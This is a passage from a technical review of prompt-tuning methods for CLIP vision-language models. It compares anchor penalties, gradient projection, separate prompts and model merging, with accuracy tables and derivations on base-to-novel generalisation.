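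Better training can recover most of the lost transfer accuracy without changing the module. *SAMPLe* (2026) trains CoOp's prompt with a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions where small changes to the trained values don't raise the training loss much. The transfer average rises from 63.88% to 65.85%, and FGVCAircraft recovers from 18.47% to 23.61%. In Ma and colleagues' four-shot ResNet-50 runs, restricting the prompt to the directions it took early in training raised the average from 53.68% to 58.12%. Both methods leave the prompt's form unchanged, so CoOp's poor transfer seems to come largely from the values training gives the prompt.

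### Prompts in the image encoder

An image-encoder prompt trained only on photographs also changes the features of every sketch, unlike a text prompt. Ma and colleagues argue that image prompts may generalise less well than text prompts because images vary in lighting, viewpoint and domain in ways that text doesn't. They trained only text prompts, so they didn't test this.

The average scores don't show that image prompts harm generalisation. KgCoOp, which has only a text prompt, averages 60.11% on the shifted ImageNets and 65.51% in transfer, while PromptSRC, which has prompts in both encoders, averages 60.65% and 65.81%. Both fall below the frozen model on EuroSAT. The two methods also differ in their losses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an image prompt. The domain-shift test of DCPL, another method in Abbas and colleagues' comparison, used a variant that keeps CLIP's original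 image token and treats the image-specific prompt as an auxiliary input, apparently as a precaution.

Changing the image features can also help when the images are very different from CLIP's usual ones. On TerraIncognita, fully tuning the image encoder beats CoOp by 14 points.

Satellite and aerial images are another such case. Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025), in *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, trained CoOp, CoCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC on nine datasets, with 7 to 47 classes and resolutions from 0.1 to 30 metres, and tested transfer between every pair. PromptSRC transferred most robustly, and MaPLe, which also has prompts in the image encoder, did well between dissimilar datasets. Yet after training on ImageNet, PromptSRC scores 45.50% on EuroSAT's satellite images, almost three points below the frozen model, so its robustness across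 remote sensing datasets doesn't extend to prompts learned from everyday photographs.

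## Penalties that keep the tuned model close to the frozen one

Stopping early limits how long a prompt can move. Another remedy lets training run to the end but limits how far the model's outputs can move, by adding an anchor penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda D$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the base classes, $D$ is a distance between the tuned model and the frozen one, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary tuning, and with a very large $\lambda$ the tuned model nearly matches the frozen one. The methods differ mainly in what $D$ compares.

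### Text features of the base classes

KgCoOp keeps CoOp's shared prompt and holds its text features near those of the handwritten prompt. If $t_k$ is the handwritten text feature of base class $k$ and $t'_k$ the learned one, the penalty is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|t'_k - t_k\|^2$$

and Yao and colleagues set $\lambda = 8$. The handwritten features never change, so they need computing only once. Training takes 6 milliseconds per image, the same as CoOp.

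With 16 shots, KgCoOp averages 80.73% on base classes and 73.60% on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 77.0. Compared with Yao and colleagues' own run of CoOp, the penalty lowers base accuracy by 1.9 points and raises novel accuracy by 5.6. With four shots, KgCoOp beats CoOp on base classes too, by 79.92% to 78.43%, presumably because the frozen model's knowledge helps more when training images are scarce.

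The learned text features end up very close to the handwritten ones, with an average squared distance of 0.006, or a cosine similarity of about 0.997. Base accuracy is nevertheless 11 points above the frozen model's. Even this small a shift can change predictions, because its length of about 0.08 is four times the 0.02 margin between "dog" and "fox" in the first section's example.

### Why this also protects novel classes

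The protection reaches novel classes through the shared prompt, and the Jacobians from the earlier derivation show how. A small prompt change $d$ moves the text feature of class $k$ by about $J_k d$, so the penalty is roughly the average of $\|J_k d\|^2$ over the base classes. Suppose the Jacobian of a novel class $n$ were exactly the average of the base ones. Then

$$\|J_n d\|^2 \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|J_k d\|^2$$

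because the squared length of an average is never greater than the average of the squared lengths. Holding the base features still would hold the novel feature still as well.

Real class names differ from the average, so the protection is incomplete. But the training gradient reaches the prompt only through the base text features. To first order, every change training makes to the prompt therefore changes at least one of those features, and the penalty measures that change. The penalty can still be weak when a change to the prompt shifts the base features slightly and a novel feature a lot. KgCoOp's novel accuracy is below the frozen model's on four of the 11 datasets, with the largest gap, nearly five points, on DTD.

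### Text features of classes without images

Text features need no images, so a penalty can also cover other class names directly. Ma and colleagues do this with their Novel Feature Learner (NFL), whose penalty is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - t_i'^{\top} t_i\big)$$

where the sum runs over $n$ classes without training images and each $t_i$ is an average over 80 handwritten templates. The weight is 1. In the base-to-novel test, NFL uses the names of the actual novel classes. When nobody knows the future classes, it uses 100 random class names from ImageNet.

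Adding the NFL loss term to SubPT raised average accuracy on novel classes from 62.30% to 66.91%, still below the frozen model's. Average accuracy on base classes also rose slightly, to 72.96%. On EuroSAT's novel classes, NFL closed only a third of the gap between SubPT and the frozen model. In cross-dataset transfer, the average gain was half a point.

A simpler way to use the names of the novel classes is available to a user who knows which classes have no training images. As with TaskRes or a cache, the user can use the handwritten prompt for those classes. In the standard test with ViT-B/16, combining CoOp on the base classes with the handwritten prompt on the novel ones would give a harmonic mean of 78.2. KgCoOp scores only 77.0, so a more useful penalty would have to do more than limit the loss of accuracy on novel classes.

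### Image features and predictions

Prompts in both encoders also move the image features, so a penalty on text alone leaves half of the model free. PromptSRC, from Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, covers both sides and the predictions as well:

$$D = \lambda_1 \|f' - f\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|t' - t\|_1 + D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms of PromptSRC's penalty add up the absolute differences between tuned and frozen features. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the tuned and frozen predicted probabilities are. The frozen text features are averages over several templates. After training, PromptSRC also averages the prompts from all epochs with weights that follow a Gaussian curve, on the assumption that early prompts have learned too little and late ones are too specific to the task. It scores 84.26% on base classes and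 76.10% on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 79.97%. In 2026, Ghiasvand and colleagues still use the same three terms, with a symmetric version of the divergence.

The prediction term has a simple interpretation. Let $e$ be the true label as probabilities (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest), $q$ the frozen model's prediction and $p$ the tuned model's. If the divergence is $\sum q \log(q/p)$, the form common in distillation, its gradient with respect to the class scores is $p - q$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $p - e$. With equal weights they add up to

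$$(p - e) + (p - q) = 2\left(p - \frac{e + q}{2}\right)$$

so the two terms together train the model towards the average of the true label and the frozen prediction. If the frozen model gives 30% to the right aircraft and 70% to a wrong one, the target becomes 65% and 35%. The tuned model inherits part of the mistake, but the correct class always has at least half of the target.

### Agreement across altered inputs

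CoPrompt, from Roy and Etemad (2023), in *Consistency-guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, gives the two models different inputs. The frozen text encoder receives a descriptive sentence about the class from a language model, while the tuned one receives the class name with the learned prompt. On the image side, the two models receive differently altered versions of the same picture. The penalty is

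$$D = 2 - \cos(t'_y, s_y) - \cos(f'(x), f(x'))$$

where $s_y$ is the frozen feature of the sentence for the correct class $y$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the image. Because the inputs differ, the frozen model itself would not bring this penalty to zero. The tuned model can do better than a copy by keeping what survives the alterations and by moving its text features towards the richer descriptions.

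CoPrompt also trains adapters on top of both encoders, which brings it to about 5 million parameters. It scores 84.00% on base classes and 77.23% on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 80.48.

### Whole sets of features

All these penalties compare each item with its own frozen counterpart. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-OT*, argue that this is too strict and compare whole sets of features instead. For each training image $i$, they join the image feature and the text feature of its label into one vector, $x_i$ for the frozen model and $x'_i$ for the tuned one. The penalty is the optimal-transport cost

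$$D = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, c(x'_i, x_j)$$

where $c$ is a distance and $\gamma$ says how much of each tuned vector to match with each frozen one. The entries of $\gamma$ can't be negative, and with $n$ images every row and column must add up to $1/n$. Matching each vector only with its own counterpart is one permitted choice, so the transport cost can never be higher than the item-by-item penalty. In practice the computation runs within each training batch.

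Chen and colleagues prove that this transport penalty allows at least as many prompts as an item-by-item penalty with the same tolerance. Allowing more prompts doesn't by itself imply better generalisation, since having no penalty allows every prompt. Joining the image and text features does matter, though. Suppose tuning exchanged the image features of a dog and a fox but left their text features unchanged. The model would misclassify both images. A transport penalty on image features alone would be zero, because the set of features is the same as before, but a joint penalty would penalise the exchange because the image features are now paired with different text features.

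They also ran the most useful comparison of penalties, with the same deep prompts throughout and without altered inputs or prompt averaging.

| Penalty | Base (%) | Novel (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.20 | 71.21 | 77.16 |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | 84.20 | 74.68 | 79.16 |
| Cosine, with CoPrompt's adapters | 83.12 | 75.25 | 78.99 |
| PromptSRC's three terms | 84.41 | 74.89 | 79.37 |
| Transport, image and text separately | 84.50 | 75.48 | 79.74 |
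| Transport, image and text joined | 84.81 | 76.25 | 80.30 |

Adding a penalty matters more than which one is used. Every penalty adds at least 3.4 points on novel classes, while the best and worst differ by only 1.6 points. The Euclidean version was run with a weight of 10, which Chen and colleagues chose for their own method, so it might do better with a weight tuned for it.

Deep prompts with no penalty already have a harmonic mean of 77.16, about the same as KgCoOp's. Much of PromptSRC's lead over KgCoOp therefore comes from its prompts. PromptSRC's penalty adds 3.7 points on novel classes here. The full method reaches 76.10%, so averaging the prompts and varying the templates probably add about another point. CoPrompt's full score on novel classes is two points above the cosine row. Its altered inputs may explain the difference, but so may the link between its image and text prompts.

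Penalising only one set of features improves novel accuracy only slightly, to 71.75% with transport on text features and 72.94% with transport on image features. A margin depends on both features, so if the penalty constrains only one, training can still change the margin through the other.

### Averaging tuned and frozen features

ManiPT, the 2026 method of Yang and colleagues, builds closeness into the model as well as the loss. It adds the frozen feature $z$ to the prompted feature $h$ and rescales the sum:

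$$f' = \frac{z + h}{\|z + h\|}$$

ManiPT averages the tuned and frozen features for both images and text. If both features have length one, their average is at half the tuned feature's angle from the frozen one, whatever the training does. ManiPT then adds a cosine penalty, with a weight of 12, that keeps the averaged features close to the frozen image features and to language-model descriptions of the classes. The ablation tests these parts separately.

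| Averaging | Cosine penalty | Descriptions | Base (%) | Novel (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 82.91 | 64.15 | 72.82 |
| Yes | No | No | 84.85 | 68.32 | 75.71 |
| No | Yes | No | 82.85 | 76.50 | 79.54 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 85.65 | 77.58 | 81.42 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 85.82 | 78.67 | 82.09 |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain on novel classes, adding more than 12 points without averaging. Averaging mainly helps the base classes once the penalty is in place. The penalty's effect is much larger than in Chen and colleagues' comparison, partly because the unpenalised baseline is worse. Yang and colleagues use 16 vectors per layer instead of four and train for up to 50 epochs instead of 30, so their unpenalised prompts can do more harm.

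The descriptions add another point on novel classes. Replacing the single handwritten phrase with a set of handwritten templates adds only 0.2 points, so the content of the anchor seems to matter more than the number of phrases. Sang and colleagues pursue a similar idea with several concept phrases per class.

Yang and colleagues also report that ManiPT's base accuracy is 78.95% with an L2 penalty, compared with 85.82% with a cosine penalty. For unit-length features, the squared distance is $2(1 - \cos)$, so the two penalties should behave alike once their weights match. They attribute the difference to applying the L2 penalty before rescaling the features to unit length, which means it also penalises changes in length that don't affect the prediction.

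The other penalties need the frozen model only during training, but ManiPT runs both the frozen and tuned models on every test image. Yang and colleagues measured 6.96 milliseconds per image for ManiPT, compared with 3.50 for CoOp, 3.87 for PromptSRC and 4.07 for CoPrompt. Training on ImageNet's base half took 34 seconds per epoch for ManiPT and about 250 for PromptSRC and CoPrompt. MaPLe, which has no penalty, took 242, so the penalty can't be the main reason PromptSRC and CoPrompt train more slowly. Each method ran with its own default settings, and differences in batch size may explain much of the gap.

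### How novel accuracy can rise above the frozen model's

On average, four of these methods exceed the frozen model's novel accuracy of 74.22%, so they do more than undo the damage from tuning. The table shows where they gain and lose accuracy.

| Dataset, novel classes | Frozen (%) | KgCoOp (%) | PromptSRC (%) | CoPrompt (%) | Prompt-OT (%) | ManiPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 64.05 | 64.34 | 73.90 | 78.57 | 75.27 | 83.72 |
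| DTD | 59.90 | 54.99 | 62.97 | 64.73 | 64.00 | 68.56 |
| SUN397 | 75.35 | 76.53 | 78.47 | 80.03 | 78.90 | 80.18 |
| FGVCAircraft | 36.29 | 33.55 | 37.87 | 39.33 | 36.57 | 39.87 |
| StanfordCars | 74.89 | 75.04 | 74.97 | 74.40 | 74.80 | 75.61 |
| Flowers102 | 77.80 | 74.73 | 76.50 | 76.60 | 77.03 | 76.84 |
| Average of all 11 | 74.22 | 73.60 | 76.10 | 77.23 | 76.25 | 78.67 |

This is probably because the prompt learns what a dataset's images have in common. All of EuroSAT's classes are views from above, and all of DTD's are close-ups of textures. A prompt that adapts the features to such images can help even with classes that have no training images. EuroSAT alone accounts for between 40% and 50% of the average gain for each of the four methods. None of the methods matches the frozen model on Flowers102, whose images are ordinary photographs that CLIP already handles well.

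A simplified calculation shows why a penalty could keep this kind of learning and discard the rest. Suppose that along one direction of the prompt the training loss is a parabola with curvature $s$ and its lowest point at $d^*$, and that the penalty is $\lambda d^2/2$. The total is lowest at

$$d = \frac{s}{s + \lambda}\, d^*$$

A direction that matters to nearly all the training images has a large effect on the average loss, so its $s$ is large. With $\lambda = 1$ and $s = 9$, training keeps 90% of the move. A direction that helps with only a few odd images might have $s = 0.25$, and training then keeps 20%. The penalty therefore favours changes that many images support. These are more likely to suit the novel classes too, though a change can suit every base class and still be wrong for the novel ones.

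A model can learn the common features without a penalty. MaPLe has no penalty, and it scores almost as high as PromptSRC on EuroSAT's novel classes, but four points lower on the novel flower classes.

### Does closeness preserve the frozen model's mistakes?

The main objection to anchoring is that the frozen model is sometimes wrong. A distance penalty discourages changes that correct mistakes as much as changes that introduce them. In *Divergence-Enhanced Knowledge-Guided Context Optimization for Visual-Language Prompt Tuning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that this biases the tuned model towards its pretraining, especially when the new data differ from the pretraining data.

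KgCoOp's base accuracy is lower than that of Yao and colleagues' run of CoOp by 5.9 points on EuroSAT, 4.4 on StanfordCars and 3.0 on FGVCAircraft, all datasets on which CLIP starts out weak or middling. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the loss on base classes. Too strong a penalty can also hurt novel classes. As Chen and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty, novel accuracy first rose and then fell, while base accuracy declined.

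Li and colleagues' method, DeKg, keeps KgCoOp's penalty and adds a second term that is meant to make the learned text features statistically independent of the handwritten ones. The term is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

$$L_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{(K-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} \big(t_i'^{\top} t'_j\big)\, A_{ij}$$

Here $A$ holds the dot products between the handwritten text features after subtracting their mean. The weights are 6 for closeness and 2 for independence, and the extra term adds no parameters.

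Taken literally, the two aims conflict, because features that stay close to the handwritten ones can't be independent of them. The formula suggests that lowering the sum has a more modest effect, which is to push apart the classes with the most similar handwritten features. These are often the hardest to distinguish. The effect arises because $A_{ij}$ tends to be positive for classes with similar handwritten features and negative for dissimilar ones. For example, if two flowers have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.7 with a third, $A_{ij}$ is positive for the first pair and negative for the other two pairs. On DTD, DeKg's measured dependence on the handwritten features is between KgCoOp's and CoOp's, so it doesn't reach independence.

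| Terms added to CoOp | Base (%) | Novel (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.63 | 67.99 | 74.60 |
| Closeness (KgCoOp) | 80.73 | 73.61 | 77.00 |
| Independence | 83.13 | 69.87 | 75.93 |
| Both (DeKg) | 82.59 | 74.93 | 78.57 |

DeKg recovers nearly all the base accuracy that KgCoOp loses and also has higher novel accuracy. DeKg's lower weight on closeness is unlikely to be the reason, since KgCoOp's harmonic mean changes little with the weight, from 76.82 at 6 to 77.0 at 8. This is good evidence that the closeness penalty, used alone, was limiting learning on the base classes, and that adding a second term can correct this. Deep prompts avoid the problem in another way, and in Chen and colleagues' comparison, PromptSRC's penalty slightly raises base accuracy.

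The evidence that DeKg corrects inherited mistakes on novel classes is weaker. More than half of its average gain over KgCoOp on these classes comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy rises from 64.34% to 72.69%. Without EuroSAT, its average accuracy on novel classes is almost the same as frozen CLIP's. Its accuracy remains below CLIP's on DTD, FGVCAircraft and Flowers102. A model that only inherited CLIP's mistakes would match CLIP's accuracy, so DeKg must be making new mistakes on these three datasets.

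The extra term also doesn't reliably help with new datasets. After training on ImageNet, DeKg averages 65.33% on the ten other datasets, slightly below KgCoOp's 65.51%, and on EuroSAT it scores 43.15% compared with KgCoOp's 46.04%. Li and colleagues also added the term to TCP, a method that feeds class-level text features into the prompt. This raised TCP's transfer average from 66.29% to 66.64%, and its base and novel accuracy by about a point each.

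ManiPT's results suggest that a tuned model can keep its features close to the frozen model's without keeping its mistakes. On EuroSAT's novel classes, its final image features have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the frozen ones, yet accuracy rises by almost 20 points. Some of the gain may come from text features that have moved towards the descriptions. Yang and colleagues concede that staying close could still be too restrictive when the best solution lies far from the pretrained features.

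## Conflicting gradients, separate prompts and merged models

An anchor penalty and the classification loss usually act on the same prompt, so training follows the sum of their gradients. When the gradients conflict, the prompt settles between the minima of the two losses. Several methods try to avoid this compromise by editing the gradient, training separate prompts, or merging the tuned model with the frozen one.

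### Removing the opposing part of a gradient

Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022) introduced ProGrad in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* after seeing CoOp's one-shot accuracy on StanfordCars and OxfordPets fall below the frozen model's as training continued. ProGrad keeps CoOp's prompt and changes only the update step.

For each batch, ProGrad computes two gradients with respect to the prompt. $G_d$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. $G_g$ is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen and tuned predictions, so a step against $G_g$ brings the predictions closer to the frozen ones. The update then uses

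$$G = \begin{cases} G_d & \text{if } G_d^\top G_g \ge 0 \\[4pt] G_d - \lambda\,\dfrac{G_d^\top G_g}{\|G_g\|^2}\,G_g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classification gradient is $G_d = (3, 1)$ and the divergence gradient is $G_g = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. With $\lambda = 1$, ProGrad uses $(3,1) + (-1,1) = (2,2)$, which is at right angles to $G_g$. A small step in the direction opposite to $(2,2)$ lowers the classification loss and, to first order, leaves the divergence unchanged. With $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to CoOp. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, except at 16 shots, where they use 0.8, which keeps a fifth of the component of $G_d$ that opposes $G_g$.

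An anchor penalty always pulls the prompt back towards the frozen model. ProGrad only blocks steps that would move the predictions further away, but this can also block useful corrections. Suppose there is one image and two classes, and the frozen model gives the right class 30%. If training starts from the handwritten prompt, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient $G_g$ is zero, so the first step is an ordinary CoOp step. If that step raises the probability to 40%, the classification gradient then pushes it higher while $G_g$ pushes it back towards 30%. With only one image and two classes, these gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the projection removes the whole step and learning stops at 40%. Real batches combine many images and classes, so their gradients rarely oppose each other exactly and the prompt can still learn. The rule is still most restrictive where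 the labels contradict the frozen model.

Zhu and colleagues report that ProGrad achieves a higher harmonic mean than CoOp and CoCoOp in the base-to-novel test with four shots and ResNet-50. They also derive an upper bound on ProGrad's error that is about half of CoOp's bound when the pretraining data resemble the task data. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and this one, like the bounds discussed earlier, doesn't cover novel classes.

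ProMetaR (2024) learns the regulariser instead of setting it by hand. It updates the prompts on one part of the training data, measures the loss on the other part, and adjusts the regulariser to lower that loss. Both parts still come from the base classes.

### Separate prompts for base and novel classes

Another option is to use different trained parts for base and novel classes. DePT (2024) trains an extra classifier on adjusted feature channels for the base classes and keeps the usual comparison of image and text features for the novel ones.

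Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPC*, make the split in the prompts. They train a prompt $P$ with an existing method such as CoOp, freeze it, and train a copy $P'$ further on the base classes. At test time the model uses

$$P_{\text{base}} = 0.2\,P' + 0.8\,P, \qquad P_{\text{novel}} = 10^{-6}P' + (1 - 10^{-6})\,P$$

The copy, $P'$, trains on a harder task. For each training image, it must learn to separate the correct class from the other base classes that $P$ ranks highest.

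With CoOp as the starting method, DPC raises average base accuracy from 81.98% to 85.15%. Novel accuracy stays at 68.84% because the copy has a weight of only one in a million on novel classes. Most of the gain on base classes comes from the harder task, since base accuracy reaches only 82.23% without it.

DPC works only if the tester knows in advance whether an image belongs to a base or a novel class. A tester who knows this could, as with CoOp, use the handwritten prompt for the novel classes and get a higher harmonic mean, 79.3 compared with DPC's 76.13.

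Li and colleagues also shortened the training of both prompts, and the harmonic mean went up.

| Epochs for $P$, then for $P'$ | CoOp alone: base (%) | With DPC: base (%) | Novel, both (%) | HM with DPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 20 | 81.98 | 85.15 | 68.84 | 76.13 |
| 10, then 10 | 81.68 | 83.99 | 70.75 | 76.80 |
| 5, then 5 | 79.64 | 82.89 | 74.19 | 78.29 |

This agrees with the earlier evidence on early stopping. Plain CoOp, stopped after five epochs and with no anchor penalty, has a harmonic mean of 76.82, close to KgCoOp's 77.0.

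### Merging the tuned model with the frozen one

Merging starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned. WiSE-FT (2022) averages the frozen and fine-tuned weights, as Xia did with the EuroSAT encoder. *MERGETUNE* tests WiSE-FT on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. The shifted average below covers the usual four test sets plus ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

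| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 68.34 | 58.42 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 81.31 | 53.70 |
| Fine-tuned, then WiSE-FT | 82.51 | 60.64 |
| Fine-tuned, then MERGETUNE | 82.26 | 62.29 |
| Fine-tuned, then MERGETUNE and WiSE-FT | 82.18 | 62.90 |

Averaging the two models' weights improves accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, so it does better than a compromise between the models.

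Two other merging methods, TIES and DARE, did badly with learned prompts. TIES keeps only the largest weight changes and resolves disagreements over their sign, while DARE drops changes at random and rescales the rest. Merging CoOp with the frozen model lowered CoOp's harmonic mean from 71.66 to 66.32 with TIES and to 70.59 with DARE. Both methods were built to combine several fine-tuned models, so they may be poorly suited to a single tuned prompt.

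MERGETUNE trains the merged model instead of computing it directly. For a text prompt, let $w_0$ be the frozen text features, $\hat w$ the features from the finished prompt, and $w$ the features from a new prompt. Training minimises

$$L(w) = L_{\text{ce}}(w) + \lambda\|w - w_0\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha\, L_{\text{ce}}\big(\hat w + \alpha(w - \hat w)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The last term keeps the loss low along the straight line between the finished prompt's features and the new ones. Researchers call such a low-loss line linear mode connectivity. Ideally the method would also keep CLIP's pretraining loss low on the line from $w_0$ to $w$, but the pretraining data are not public. It therefore approximates that loss by assuming that $w_0$ is at a minimum and that the loss curves equally in every direction. What remains is the squared distance to $w_0$, which is KgCoOp's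 penalty.

Starting from CoOp, MERGETUNE raises the harmonic mean from 71.66 to 77.24, but the result is almost the same as KgCoOp's on all three tests.

| Method | Base (%) | Novel (%) | Ten other datasets (%) | Four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 63.88 | 59.28 |
| CoOp with MERGETUNE | 80.82 | 73.97 | 65.80 | 60.15 |
| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.61 | 65.51 | 60.11 |

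So nearly all of the improvement over CoOp is what the anchor alone would give. The ablation, which starts from KgCoOp, points the same way. Removing the anchor cuts novel accuracy from 73.60% to 61.86%. Removing the path term lowers base accuracy from 82.11% to 80.73% and leaves novel accuracy at 73.61%. (The figures without the path term are KgCoOp's published ones, so this comparison doesn't separate the path term from the extra training.)

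There is a mathematical reason why the path term might matter little for text prompts. Class scores are linear in the text features, and the cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores. It follows that

$$L_{\text{ce}}\big((1-\alpha)\hat w + \alpha w\big) \le (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ce}}(\hat w) + \alpha\, L_{\text{ce}}(w)$$

Before any rescaling of the mixed features, the loss on the line is never higher than the weighted average of the losses at its ends. Two good text classifiers therefore have a low-loss line between them without special training, and the path term mostly adds weight to the ordinary classification loss. The sweep over $\beta$ fits this. With $\lambda = 8$, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 2 increases base accuracy from 82.04% to 82.64% and lowers novel accuracy from 73.45% to 72.11%, as a larger weight on classification would. The argument doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, because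 the loss is not convex in the encoder's weights.

The extra stage also requires much more compute. Training KgCoOp with MERGETUNE takes about three times as much compute as training KgCoOp alone when five points are sampled on the line, and about five times as much with ten points.

### A prompt for each aim

Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, argue that the main limitation is using a single prompt, regardless of the penalty used to train it. Their method, DMC, replaces MERGETUNE's one new prompt with two.

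A model with a single number $c$ shows the idea. Suppose the task loss is $(c-1)^2$, lowest at 1, and the anchor is $c^2$ with weight $k$, lowest at 0. Minimising

$$(c-1)^2 + k c^2$$

gives $2(c-1) + 2kc = 0$, so $c = 1/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$ the answer is 0.5, and with $k = 4$ it is 0.2. Every $k$ above zero gives a compromise that minimises neither loss. With a separate number for each loss, training reaches 1 and 0 exactly, and the user can mix them afterwards as $\alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 = \alpha$.

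But mixing at $\alpha = 0.2$ only gives the same answer as $k = 4$. In one dimension, the second number lets the user choose the compromise after training but doesn't improve it. Adding dimensions isn't enough by itself. If both losses are convex, then for any mixture, some weighted sum of the losses has a minimum that is at least as good on both. Marouf and colleagues acknowledge that their scalar model can't explain an improvement beyond the single-prompt result, and leave that to experiment. One possible explanation is that mixing the text features of two prompts produces features that no single prompt could.

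DMC starts both prompts from a finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt. Let $t^s$ be the text features of the specialised prompt and $t^g$ those of the general one. The mixed feature of class $k$ is

$$t^{\alpha}_k = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,t^g_k + \alpha\, t^s_k}{\|(1-\alpha)\,t^g_k + \alpha\, t^s_k\|}$$

and the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ce}}(t^s) + 0.5\,V(t^s) + 8\,R(t^g) + 4\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha\, L_{\text{ce}}(t^\alpha)$$

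$R$ is the average of one minus the cosine between each class's feature and its handwritten counterpart. $V$, the Visual Anchor, is a divergence that keeps the specialised prompt's predictions near the frozen model's, using two differently altered versions of each image. The last term trains every mixture to classify the base images. At test time DMC mixes the features once, with $\alpha = 0.2$, so classifying an image takes the same amount of computation as with one prompt.

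The design does not fully separate the two aims, because the last term also sends classification gradients to the general prompt. With $\alpha$ averaged over its whole range, these gradients have a weight of about 2, compared with 8 for the anchor. The general prompt, which supplies 80% of the final mixture, is therefore still a compromise between the two aims. The method also depends on the task knowledge that the general prompt gains this way. When Marouf and colleagues replaced the general prompt with the handwritten features and retrained the specialised prompt, the harmonic mean fell by 2.5 points on Flowers102, 1.8 on StanfordCars and 7.4 on EuroSAT.

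They chose the form of $V$ with a symmetry principle in mind. A regulariser that has to help unseen classes, they argue, shouldn't depend on which classes happen to be in the training set. Shuffling the classes in the tuned and frozen features together should therefore leave its value unchanged. $R$ and $V$ pass this test, and a penalty that gives some base classes more weight fails it. They prove that breaking the symmetry costs novel accuracy at least

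$$\frac{I(\text{prompt};\, \text{base labels})}{\log(\text{number of novel classes})}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the prompt reveals about the base labels. The proof needs strong assumptions. One is that the symmetric alternative turns all of its capacity into information about novel classes, which ignores what the classification loss itself teaches about base classes. The one asymmetric penalty they trained did no harm in its best setting. It scored 0.21 and 0.22 points above the ordinary anchor on Caltech101 and Flowers102.

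### What opposed gradients can show

The main evidence for a bottleneck is the angle between the classification gradient and the anchor gradient. Marouf and colleagues trained single prompts with MERGETUNE's loss and measured the cosine of this angle at the end of training. A cosine of −1 means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

| Dataset | CoOp start: cosine | CoOp start: DMC's gain in HM | KgCoOp start: cosine | KgCoOp start: DMC's gain in HM |
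|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | +0.23 | −0.923 | +0.33 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | +0.36 | −0.289 | +0.32 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | +0.08 | −0.528 | +0.11 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | +0.22 | −0.580 | +0.04 |

All eight cosines are negative. However, this is what the end of training looks like for any weighted sum of two losses. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the two parts must cancel:

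$$\nabla L_{\text{ce}} = -\lambda \nabla R$$

If neither part is zero, their cosine is −1. The measured values are higher because training had not fully converged and the loss also included the path term. In the scalar example, the gradients at $c = 1/(1+k)$ are $-2k/(1+k)$ and $+2k/(1+k)$. They would still cancel if the task loss were lowest at 0.001 instead of 1, even though the two aims would hardly differ. The cosine shows that a compromise exists but doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to it. It also doesn't predict DMC's gain in these runs (correlation −0.05).

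Marouf and colleagues also tried seven changes to improve the single-prompt loss on Caltech101 and Flowers102, including distilling the frozen model's predictions, reducing the anchor's weight during training, and applying the Visual Anchor to the single prompt. Distillation gave the largest gain on Caltech101, 0.40 points, but lost 2.37 points on Flowers102. The largest gain on Flowers102 was 0.36 points, from the Visual Anchor. Retuning the anchor's weight alone gained 0.22 points on Caltech101 and 0.26 on Flowers102. In a comparable run, DMC gained 0.86 points on Flowers102.

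That comparison used one random seed. Over three seeds, DMC has little or no advantage on Flowers102. It averages 84.15 without the Visual Anchor and with the standard path weight of 4, even with the best mixing weight for each run, while a single prompt with an anchor weight of 10 averages 84.24. On Caltech101, DMC keeps a small lead, 96.41 to 96.05.

The search also failed to find DeKg's loss, described in the previous section, which does better. DeKg also trains a single text prompt, and its harmonic mean is 1.6 points higher than KgCoOp's. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a single prompt can't improve on the anchored result.

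### How much the second prompt adds

The table gives DMC's results over all 11 datasets. Marouf and colleagues calculate the harmonic mean for each dataset and then average those means, and the published scores here were calculated the same way.

| Starting method | Alone, as published | With MERGETUNE, re-run | With DMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.83 | 76.45 | 77.23 |
| KgCoOp | 76.71 | 76.43 | 76.76 |
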